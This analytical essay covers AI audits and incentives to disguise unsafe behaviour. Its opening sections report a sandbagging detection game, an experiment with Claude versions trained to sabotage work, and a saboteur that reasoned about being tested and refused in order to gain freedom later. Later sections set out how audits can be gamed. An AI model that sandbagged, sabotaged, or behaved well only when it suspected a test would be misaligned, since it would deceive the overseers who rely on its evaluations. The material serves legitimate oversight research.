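The blue team correctly classified one of the five models in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin would average two and a half. After the first phase, the team was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It was most suspicious of Yew, which was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The team had expected Yew to be more capable, so it mistook ordinary weakness for deliberate underperformance. Its estimates probably overstate its confidence, because to win it had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90%.

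The blue team relied mostly on reading the models' answers, with help from AI tools, and on changing the instructions to see whether performance improved. Neither method worked, because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model and new instructions sometimes improved the honest models just as much.

Probes did better. A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, in this case to detect signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks, but Baobab's harmless habits also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

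The most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question and see how much it improved. This revealed Cedar's full ability. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks, but a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. However, Baobab also gained 10 points on a set of science questions, so a gain did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

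Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do could train every model to stop sandbagging before measuring its abilities. This would not show whether the developer had hidden an ability on purpose. The experiment also covered only tasks with clear right answers, and did not test whether a model tends to behave dangerously.

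Asking a model whether it is sandbagging does not reliably reveal the answer. In the game, sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more often than honest models did. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that when researchers asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging, one small Llama model falsely confessed on six and a larger one on three, while three models from other families made no false confessions.

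A practice game shows how much the result depends on the red team's effort. The red team made only a token attempt to win, and the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the honest models. So d depends on the developer as well as the auditor. It falls as the developer puts more effort into the disguise, and a developer would take that into account when deciding how much effort to make. The illustration leaves this out by treating k and d as separate numbers.

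The final game also suggests that disguise can reduce a model's performance. Oak scored 8% below the model it came from on some reasoning tasks where it was not supposed to hide anything. A developer selling such a model would have to count that loss as part of k.

### Sabotage without disguise

Anthropic ran a similar test on its own audit process and got a much better result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without that training. An automated auditing agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with the five models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results.

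The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the others. The automated auditor's summary and average scores revealed only one saboteur. The auditor had usually flagged the sabotage when it assessed individual conversations, but that evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them, many with milder problems. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

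The automated auditor's result may be a little too pessimistic. Even the two honest models behaved worse than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have exposed all three saboteurs by itself if they had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The human auditor's result may be too optimistic. The saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. Three successes out of three are also weak evidence of a high detection rate, because an auditor who caught 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row about one time in 20.

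More importantly, the researchers did not train these models to hide their behaviour from an audit. In the terms of the illustration, the experiment is evidence about u, the chance of catching undisguised unsafe behaviour, while the sandbagging game is evidence about d, the chance of catching it when it is disguised. The two results therefore don't conflict, and the gap between them is to be expected if disguise works.

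### Can a clean assessment be trusted?

Anthropic uses its alignment audits, which look for signs that a model is pursuing unintended goals, as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the report generally presented the evidence clearly but questioned the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was about how likely the alignment assessment was to catch a misaligned model. METR saw a risk that the model had recognised it was being tested, in which case a clean result would be weak evidence that the model was aligned.

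Anthropic's best evidence against METR's objection is the saboteur audit, which it had published about six weeks earlier. That experiment makes it unlikely that Anthropic would miss a model that openly sabotaged its work. It can't settle the objection, because the saboteurs weren't trained to recognise tests. Treutlein and colleagues say that models might avoid detection by recognising tests, and they leave the question to future research.

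One transcript shows that the concern is realistic. A saboteur received an order to release a model without authorisation. In its written reasoning, it mentioned its hidden goal, considered whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom later. It then refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

METR's doubts about the assessment don't necessarily mean that the overall risk is high. Anthropic writes that in one such exercise, METR and an internal team both endorsed its conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. This can be reasonable if other evidence, such as limits on what the model can do, also supports the conclusion. But the less the assessment can detect, the more the conclusion depends on that other evidence, which may weaken as models become more capable.

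### Planted cases and real ones

All these detection experiments use behaviour that researchers planted, because otherwise nobody could check the auditor's answers. Real concealment could be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to underperform automatically, so the models did not have to work out when or how to do it. A model that developed the behaviour by itself might have to reason about it, and an auditor might be able to read that reasoning. The model's internal activity might also represent the behaviour more clearly, which would help the probes.

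Real cases may also be harder than planted ones. Training on one correct answer reversed the planted sandbagging, but a model that was hiding its abilities for a purpose might resist, or perform well in training and go back to underperforming elsewhere. Planted behaviour can also carry traces of how researchers planted it. *AuditBench* (2026), which gave versions of a Llama model 14 different hidden behaviours, found that models confessed more readily if they had learned the behaviour from invented documents rather than example conversations. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suspect that the training method may partly explain their saboteurs' incriminating statements.

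Auditors also behave differently when they know that someone has planted concealed behaviour for them to find. The blue team was looking for sandbaggers, which probably contributed to its false accusations. In an ordinary audit, concealment may be rare. Suppose that one developer in 100 disguises unsafe behaviour, and that the auditor flags half of the disguised systems and 10% of the honest ones. Only about 5% of the flagged systems would actually be disguised. An auditor who knew this would hesitate to accuse anyone, even with evidence that would have been enough to win the game.

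The sandbagging game is a closer match for a developer that deliberately deceives its auditor than for models that learn to hide things by accident, and Taylor and colleagues say it represents a malicious developer fairly well. Even so, the rules favoured the blue team in some ways. They barred the red team from training its models to defeat tools that read their internal activity. Earlier research had shown that this was possible, and a dishonest developer would not have to follow such a rule. The rules also gave the blue team the models themselves, including every instruction the models received, which an auditor with only black-box access would not have.

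## Audit designs that make disguise more expensive

A developer can easily disguise unsafe output if it knows what the auditor will check and when. Some audit designs withhold that knowledge or make it less useful, and others let the auditor see more of the developer's systems and records. Researchers have tried most of these designs only on small decision-making models or in simulations, so the figures below are better evidence of how each design works than of how hard it would be for a frontier developer to beat it.

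### Hiding the test items

Meta's public library of advertisements shows what can happen when a company sees an auditor's questions. Regulators in Japan were searching the library for scam advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scams that came up. The library then looked clean to the regulators, and Meta avoided the expense of verifying advertisements systematically.

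The paper proposes an audit that hides from the company which of its model's answers are being checked. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate cases, such as loan applications. The company runs its model on all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then draws a random sample of cases and looks up the answers using private information retrieval, an encryption technique that lets someone read a database entry without the owner learning which one. The auditor sees only the answers in its sample, so the company reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit. A lookup in a one-gigabyte database takes about a tenth of a second.

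Suppose the company accepts 60% of one group and 45% of another, and the rules permit a gap of 10 percentage points. The auditor samples 1,000 people from each group. If the company knows who is in the sample, it can pass by changing 50 answers, which narrows the gap in the sample by five points.

Now hide those 2,000 people among 20,000 candidates, again half from each group. The company can't tell which answers matter, so it has to narrow the gap among all the candidates. Five points now take 500 changes, and even then the company has about an even chance of failing, because a random sample will often show a slightly larger gap than the full set. To pass reliably, it needs a margin. The paper proves that the company will pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it changes this many answers:

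(g − t + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

Here g is the true gap among the candidates and t is the permitted gap. The smaller group has n people in the sample and N in the candidate set. For a 95% chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.094. The company would therefore change (0.05 + 0.094) × 10,000, or about 1,440 answers, which leaves a gap of less than one point across the whole set. The formula is conservative, and if sampling error follows a normal distribution, about 850 changes would be enough.

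Changing 1,440 answers takes software hardly more effort than changing 50, so the design does little to raise k, the cost of disguise. It has more effect on d, the chance of detecting disguise, if the auditor also has some canaries, which are cases whose honest answers it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the company alters a canary, it exposes itself. In the example, the company alters 2.5% of the answers when it knows the sample and about 7% when it doesn't. Adding more candidates would not raise that share, since the number of changes grows in proportion, so the extra risk of detection comes entirely from the margin.

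The researchers calculated detection rates for several real datasets, assuming that the company tries to hide half of its unfairness. With 50 canaries, the results include:

| What the model predicts, and the groups | Company knows the sample | Sample is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

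In the illustration, the developer with a disguise cost of 5 switches to fixing its system once d exceeds 25%. Hiding the sample would change that developer's decision only in the credit card case. The hate speech rates are so low because the company needed to change very few answers. The original gap was under one percentage point, and the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases.

Hiding the sample does not help against a company that can disguise everything at once. The company knows that all the candidates belong to an audit, so it could answer them with a different model from the one its customers use. Similarly, a language model developer could secretly run stronger filters on the auditor's account. This would improve its answers to every candidate, and it wouldn't need to know which ones counted. Canaries sent from ordinary customer accounts could still reveal the difference.

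### Keeping the answer key private

An auditor that knows the correct answers can check whether disguise has introduced errors. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor that has collected its own cases, such as people whose employment status it knows. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually make some of them wrong, so the auditor measures the error rate as well as the gap between groups. It flags the company if the error rate is higher than an honest model's would plausibly be.

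This design works only if the company doesn't have the auditor's data. A company that has the data can work out which sets of answers would look both fair and accurate enough, and submit one of them. The proof requires only that such a set exists. If none did, the auditor would already know that the company was unfair and wouldn't need an audit.

A company that doesn't have the auditor's data can best hide unfairness by changing as few answers as possible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with models that predicted employment from US census data or recognised features in photographs of celebrities. These could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, nearly all the unfairness in most of the models. The researchers then set a limit on errors, based on the accuracy that good models reach on the same task, and increased the number of examples the auditor checked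 from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to recognise smiling, the unfairness the company could hide fell to zero. In the other three cases, the company could still hide some unfairness even in the largest audits.

A larger audit may not solve the problem. Suppose, for example, that honest models get up to 20% of cases wrong, so the auditor flags only companies with a higher error rate. A company whose model gets 17% wrong can add three percentage points of errors without being flagged. In an audit of 1,000 people, half from each group, it can turn 30 correct answers into wrong ones. If all 30 are in one group, the gap between the groups narrows by six points. An audit of 10,000 people measures the error rate more precisely, but the company can then change 300 answers and still narrow the gap by six points.

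Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models differ little in accuracy and the auditor can set a tight limit. The same is probably true of requests that any safe model should refuse. An auditor would have more trouble with questions on which experts disagree, such as whether an answer about chemistry would really help someone make a weapon. In the paper's theory, the method also has no chance of detection when the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because a model's answers can then be made fairer without becoming less accurate.

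### Scoring the worst equivalent wording

When an auditor uses an automatic detector to score content for harm, a company can lower its score by choosing wording the detector misses. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines this problem on platforms that recommend content to users such as children. A platform could keep recommending a harmful post but change its caption, or pick a paraphrase that scores lower.

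The proposed remedy is for the auditor to publish groups of post versions that mean the same thing and give every version the highest harm score in its group. If the detector gives one version of a harmful post 0.95 and another 0.15, both count as 0.95. The platform then gains nothing by swapping one for the other and has to recommend less harmful content to improve its score.

The remedy also limits the share of a passing platform's recommendations that can be harmful. Each harmful group has a highest score, and α is the lowest of these. The harmful share can't exceed the platform's average score divided by α. In one of the paper's examples, α is 0.85 and the platform passes with an average score of up to 0.20, so at most 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, of its recommendations can be harmful. If the auditor scores each version separately, α is replaced by the lowest score of any harmful version,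 which is 0.10. The limit is then 200%, so it has no effect.

Burnat and Davidson simulated 500 catalogues of content, from which a platform chose recommendations to maximise its own benefit while passing the audit. When the auditor scored versions separately, the platform passed while recommending only harmful content. With the remedy, which gives each version its group's highest score, the average harmful share was 11.6%. The remedy also reduced the platform's benefit from 0.887 to 0.684 on the paper's scale, so the platform would have a reason to resist it. When each version received its group's average score instead, 26.6% of recommendations were harmful.

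The simulation almost guaranteed a large difference, because every harmful post had a low-scoring version that was also slightly more valuable to the platform. A real platform might have fewer such opportunities. The remedy also fails if the detector misses every version of some harmful post. If the highest score is 0.05, the ceiling becomes 400%. Even rare grouping mistakes are dangerous, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the one harmful version that the auditor had labelled harmless. The auditor therefore has to check each version rather than rely on good average accuracy.

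This design also hurts honest companies, because a harmless post gets a bad score if the detector scores any version of it badly. That can raise a, the chance that the auditor fails a safe system. In the illustration, raising a made fixing less attractive.

An auditor of a language model could borrow the idea by asking each dangerous question in many ways and grading the model on its worst answer. A developer that had trained the model to refuse only the exact wording of a known test would gain little. It would have to anticipate the other wordings too, which at some point might take as much work as making the model refuse reliably.

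### Choosing when to audit

A company can also behave well only while the auditor is watching. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports a figure about its system 12 times, as it might every six months for six years. In the rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the reported figure differs from it by too much to be sampling error. The difference needed to trigger a flag is about three percentage points if the company bases its figure on 1,000 cases, and about ten points if it uses 100.

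The company can cheat in five ways. It can overstate its figure by five points every time, report the best of five estimates, or report figures that are two rounds old. It can cut its sample from 1,000 cases to 100, so that an overstatement of five points falls within the margin of error. Or it can overstate the figure only in rounds that the auditor won't check. For each of three of these methods, the table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor detects it.

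| Audit schedule | Overstates every time | Cuts its sample | Overstates only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, which the company knows in advance | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500 | 2 | 2 | Never |
| Every fourth round, then every round once the auditor sees a suspicious gap | 4 | Never | Never |

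Audits every third round took 2.7 rounds on average to detect the company that reported its best estimate, and random audits took 2.3. When the auditor used a stricter rule to avoid false alarms over repeated audits, the averages rose to 4.2 and 2.8. Regular audits took 6.4 rounds to detect old figures. But reporting old figures did the company little good, because the true figure moved up and down at random, so an old one was about as likely to be worse as better.

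The suspicion-driven audit takes longer than regular audits to detect a constant overstatement, but it then checks every later round, which halves the paper's measure of harm in unchecked rounds. The simulated company keeps overstating after the auditor detects it, so the measure falls only because fewer rounds go unchecked. More frequent checks don't catch a company that cuts its sample, because the overstatement stays within the margin of error. Requiring a minimum sample size solves that problem, but it would also flag an honest company with few cases.

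None of the five schedules detects a company that cheats only between audits. The company in the simulation knows every audit date in advance, even the random ones. Burnat and Davidson expect that a secret schedule would help but did not test one. A simple calculation supports them. If the auditor secretly picks four of the 12 rounds, a company that overstates its figure in one round has a one-in-three chance of being caught, and a company that does so in three rounds has a chance of about 75%.

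An AI system can also change between audits without any cheating, for example when the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an audit's conclusions should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would combine periodic deep reviews with extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Continuous monitoring would leave a developer no unwatched period to exploit, but the developer could still hide unsafe output if it controlled which activity the monitor recorded.

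### When privacy limits what the auditor sees

A developer can exploit where an auditor looks as well as when. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* models an audit that adds noise to its figures to protect people's privacy, and a developer that works hardest on the harms the auditor sees best. Because the audit's total privacy loss is fixed, making the figure for one kind of harm more accurate makes the figures for the others noisier.

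In the paper's worked example, three kinds of harm are equal in size, but one matters three times as much as each of the others. If the auditor watches them equally, the developer leaves 84% of each in place. If the auditor instead gives the most important harm 60% of its follow-up work and 80% of the privacy allowance, the developer leaves 69% of that harm and 95% of the other two. This change reduces total harm by about 5% when harms are weighted by importance, but increases it by about 3% when they are weighted equally.

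The paper proves that watching some harms more closely than others makes matters worse in a simple case, where two harms are otherwise identical and missing the less visible one matters at least as much. The outcome is then worse than if the developer divided its safety work equally. In other cases, the auditor may do better by deliberately watching the most important harms most closely.

The paper also offers a method for dividing the auditor's effort that accounts for how the developer will respond. In preliminary simulations, the method improved on an equal division by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when they didn't. These percentages overstate the benefit to the public because they measure a score that gives more weight to harm the auditor sees poorly. In the worked example, that score fell by 17%, but the weighted harm fell by only 5%. For the method to work, someone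 other than the developer must add the noise, since a developer that controlled it could blur whatever it wanted to hide.

### How deep the auditor can look

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers, so a developer must keep the disguise consistent with more evidence than under black-box access. Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which combine access to the model with access to the company. The last column gives their view of what was feasible in January 2026.

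| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it assumes about honesty | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, with filters on and off; a few internal documents | Relies heavily on the company's statements, including about training | Available |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Partial access to internal workings; samples of training logs; staff interviews; repeats of some company tests | Checks some statements, but may miss deliberate deception | Possible by mid-2026, with investment |
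| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed records of computing use; authority to examine any area of concern | Aims to address deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Treats active deception as a possibility to rule out | Not yet feasible |

Each level prevents some kinds of disguise. A Level 1 auditor can test the model with its filters off, but the developer might have supplied a version prepared for the audit. A Level 2 auditor can check that the audited model matches the deployed one by comparing their statistical signatures. Detailed records of computing use make it harder to hide a whole training run, because the developer would also have to account for the hardware it used.

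White-box access raises d only if auditors have methods that work. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had the models themselves but classified only two of the five correctly at the end. No published experiment appears to have compared detection rates across the four access levels.

Audits need breadth as well as depth because a developer may have research models, customised versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor with complete access to one well-behaved model could correctly report that it is safe and still miss a more dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues similarly point out that a company might protect its public service well while leaving the model's files exposed to theft. A thief could then run the model without the safeguards that the auditor had approved.

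Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also write that higher levels may be appropriate where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Frontier developers seem to have such incentives, but auditors could not yet carry out the two levels designed to deal with deliberate deception.

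## What happens when an audit finding has weak consequences

A developer that fails an audit may still be free to release its system. Let the blocking probability b be the chance that a failed audit stops deployment. The illustration has so far assumed that b is 1, so a system that fails is never deployed. If b is 0, the developer can ignore the auditor.

### Partial enforcement

With b included, the developer's payoffs are:

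- V(1 − ub) for submitting the unsafe system openly
- V(1 − db) − k − d·e·P for disguising it
- V(1 − ab) − F for fixing it

The example below keeps the strict standard and the cheap disguise from before (V = 100, F = 30, P = 200, k = 5, u = 0.5, d = 0.2, a = 0.05). It changes only b and e, where e is the chance that detected disguise leads to punishment.

| Consequences | Submit openly | Disguise | Fix | Chance that the audit fails the unsafe system | Chance that an unsafe system is deployed |
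|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0, e = 0) | **100** | 95 | 70 | 50% | 100% |
| Partial (b = 0.5, e = 0.1) | 75 | **81** | 67.5 | 20% | 90% |
| Strong (b = 1, e = 0.5) | 50 | 55 | **65** | Developer fixes it first | 0% |

When a bad audit result has no consequences, the developer has no reason to spend 5 on a disguise or 30 on a repair. It submits the system as it is and deploys it whatever the auditor finds. The audit doesn't change what the developer does, but its results are as accurate as the auditor's skill allows, and a careful customer could use them.

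Under partial enforcement, the consequences of a bad result are serious enough for developers to disguise unsafe output, but not serious enough for them to make their systems safe. Because of the disguise, the auditor now fails only 20% of unsafe systems. Suppose that 20 of every 100 developers have unsafe systems. With no consequences, 86 systems pass and 10 of those are unsafe, or about 12%. With partial enforcement, 92 pass and 16 are unsafe, or about 17%. A pass is therefore less informative, although partial enforcement spares the public two of the 20 unsafe systems.

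The public can even end up less safe. With e at 0.1, the developer switches to disguise when b passes 0.3, and the share of unsafe systems that are deployed jumps from about 85% to about 94%. A regulator would have to raise b to 0.75 to bring the share back down to 85%.

### Blocking and punishing do different work

Raising e alone stops the developer from disguising its system but doesn't get it to fix the system. If b stays at 0.5 and every detected disguise leads to punishment, the payoff from disguise falls to 45. The developer then submits openly, because that yields 75 and fixing yields only 67.5. Raising b alone leads the developer to disguise its system, because with b at 1 and e at 0.1 the payoffs are the same as under the strict standard earlier.

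Fixing the model is the developer's best choice only if b, the share of audit failures that block deployment, exceeds two thirds. Otherwise, the developer would rather leave the unsafe output unfixed and undisguised and risk failing the audit. Enforcement against disguise, e, must also be strong enough that 15b + 40e exceeds 25 in this example. That requires e to be above 0.25 if every failure blocks deployment, and above about 0.36 if only 70% do.

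This is an argument for punishing concealment before attaching large consequences to audit results, so that developers are honest in early audits. But unsafe systems would stay on the market in the meantime, which may be unacceptable if one of them could help someone make a weapon.

Weak rules don't backfire in every model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reports that Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that weak safety regulation could reduce investment in safety, but this effect does not appear in its own model, which includes competition between the firms that buy AI. In the illustration, the problem arises only because disguise costs the developer so little. If k were above 30, the developer would never choose disguise over open submission, and it would switch directly from submitting openly to fixing once b passed two thirds.

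### Reputation and liability

Customers can punish a developer even if no regulator does. Suppose b and e are both 0, but a published failure costs the developer R in lost business. The payoffs are then 100 − 0.5R for open submission, 95 − 0.2R for disguise and 70 − 0.05R for fixing. If R is 50, the payoffs are 75, 85 and 67.5, so the developer disguises the system. Disguise is the best choice for any R between about 17 and 167.

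Reputation works like b because it increases the loss from failing, whatever caused the failure. It would act like a fine only if customers reacted more strongly to concealment than to an ordinary bad result. If R is 100, fixing would be the best option if the discovery of a disguise brought an extra loss of more than 50. Reputation has neither effect if the results stay confidential.

The company that loses business may also not be the one that built the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. The agency's reputation suffers, but the model's supplier is affected only through the fees it can charge. Because those fees don't fully reward investment in safety, the supplier may invest too little. The analysis covers everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

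Liability for harm is different because it depends on whether the system was safe, not on what the auditor saw. Suppose a deployed unsafe system has a 10% chance of causing harm for which the developer must pay 350, an expected cost of 35. With no other consequences, the developer gets 65 from submitting the system openly, 60 from disguising its output and 70 from fixing it, so it fixes the system even though the audit has no force. However, a company can't pay out more than it has, so liability is weakest against the largest harms. If this developer could pay only 200, the expected cost would be 20 and it would leave the system unsafe.

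A law can undo this effect by protecting developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of a state bill that offered civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model if a designated private body had certified the model. In the example, immunity after a pass would raise the payoff from open submission to 82.5 and from disguise to 88, while fixing would stay at 70. Disguise would have the highest payoff, so the developer would pay for it to gain immunity.

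California dropped the immunity. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that a developer had an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The clause covers whether the audit took place, not its result, and it is unclear how much weight courts will give the audit. If a pass only halved the damages in the example, disguise would still yield the most, at 74, compared with 73.75 for open submission and 70 for fixing.

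### Twice the inspections, slightly less pollution

The closest field evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the state's environmental regulator, that doubled the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, whereas it normally sent inspectors where it expected trouble. Inspectors found more violations, but the plants' compliance improved only slightly.

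Duflo and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor targeting. The regulator reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, and random inspections found fewer of them than the inspections it targeted itself. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might visit those it thought dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

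For a plant over the limit but not extremely so, more inspections mostly led to more paperwork. The experiment raised the chance of a finding but didn't change the consequences. It isn't a clean test of b or e, because it changed which plants were inspected as well as how often, and the inspectors were government officials rather than private auditors. It still suggests that doubling the number of AI audits would achieve little if a regulator acted only on the most alarming results.

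### New York City's hiring audits

The illustration assumes that an audit takes place, but many employers covered by New York City's Local Law 144 seem to have found it easier not to have one. The city passed the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It requires employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. The auditor compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

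The law sets no limit on the gap between groups, so an employer can keep using a tool that does badly. In the illustration's terms, b is 0. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, but each day of use counts as a separate violation. Publishing a bad result also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination, so employers have a reason to avoid auditors altogether.

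For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that largely take over a decision from a human, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says the law appears too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

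Enforcement was also so weak that an employer who knew the record would have had little to fear from ignoring the law. A New York State Comptroller review published in December 2025 found that the city's consumer protection department had received only two complaints about the law in about two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

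### What stands behind AI audits

The rules for AI developers vary widely in what they demand and in what happens to a company that falls short.

| Measure | Duty | Sanction | Independence rule | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have a yearly outside audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | No financial interest in each other; no fee tied to the result | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
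| California SB 813 | None for developers; the state certifies expert auditors | The auditor can lose its certification | No fee tied to the result; no dependence on the developer | In force 1 January 2027; criteria due by May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General | No interest likely to impair objectivity | Compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
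| EU AI Act | Developers must evaluate the most capable general-purpose models; the European Commission can evaluate them too | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal | The Commission's experts must be independent of AI providers | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Signatories pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator | None | The auditor must be "independent", which the Accord does not define | Signed 29 September 2026 |
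| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Would embed outside evaluators in frontier developers | None unless enacted | None unless enacted | Not enacted |

#### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state Senate approved the bill 52 to 5 and the House approved it 110 to 0. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

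The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these requirements and assesses its internal controls.

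The company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore lower the standard, an option the illustration leaves out. If the framework promises little, the developer can easily comply without fixing unsafe output or disguising it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. The law penalizes a company that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The maximum penalty is the same for each violation, so a company that conceals a breach may pay no more than one that commits it openly. No clause blocks deployment after a bad audit. From 2027 a company must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in the state, but these are only administrative requirements.

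The fines look small beside the money at stake. Suppose a company with revenue of $500 million values a new system at a tenth of that. On the illustration's scale, where the system's value V is 100, a $3 million fine is 6. Suppose also that the unsafe system breaches the framework and that every breach the auditor finds leads to the full fine. The developer then gets 97 from submitting the system openly, 93.8 from disguising it and 70 from fixing it, so its best course is to submit openly and pay any fine. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, on the same assumptions, the fine would be 0.15.

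Publication may matter more than the fine. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. If a bad report cost the company in the example between about 11 and 159 in lost business, its best option would be to disguise the system. Above that range, its best option would be to fix it. These thresholds assume that customers treat a discovered disguise like any other failure. They also assume one violation per audit, though the Attorney General might allege many.

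Redactions could weaken both publicity and enforcement. The company can black out trade secrets and information that affects security, and the Attorney General also receives the redacted version. Investigators could presumably obtain the full report, which the company must keep while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

The law's whistleblower protections may do more to deter disguise than its fines. The law bars companies from retaliating against safety staff who report a violation to the state, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who built a secret filter for the auditor's account could report it even if the auditor never discovers it, and a developer has to consider that risk when it estimates d.

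#### California

California regulates AI auditors, but SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to have an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI. The CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests otherwise. Amendments in August 2026 removed a planned state commission and provisions for minimum safety standards from the bill. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed those changes.

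SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in AI risks. They can charge the companies they assess market rates, but their payment can't depend on the result, and the companies can't control them. The state can suspend or end an auditor's status for conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or failure to follow proper standards.

AB 1405 covers a wider group: anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law. According to the official summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting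 one during the audit, so an auditor could apparently seek a job there as soon as the audit ends. Auditors also may not evaluate their own earlier work, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

All these sanctions fall on the auditor. If they discourage careless or compromised audits, u and d would rise, but b stays at 0. Neither law fines a developer for deceiving its auditor.

Governor Gavin Newsom then signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 to speed up the process. The state must now publish its criteria for recognised auditors by 1 May 2027 instead of January 2028. It must also open the register of auditors in 2027, although the Mondaq summary gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

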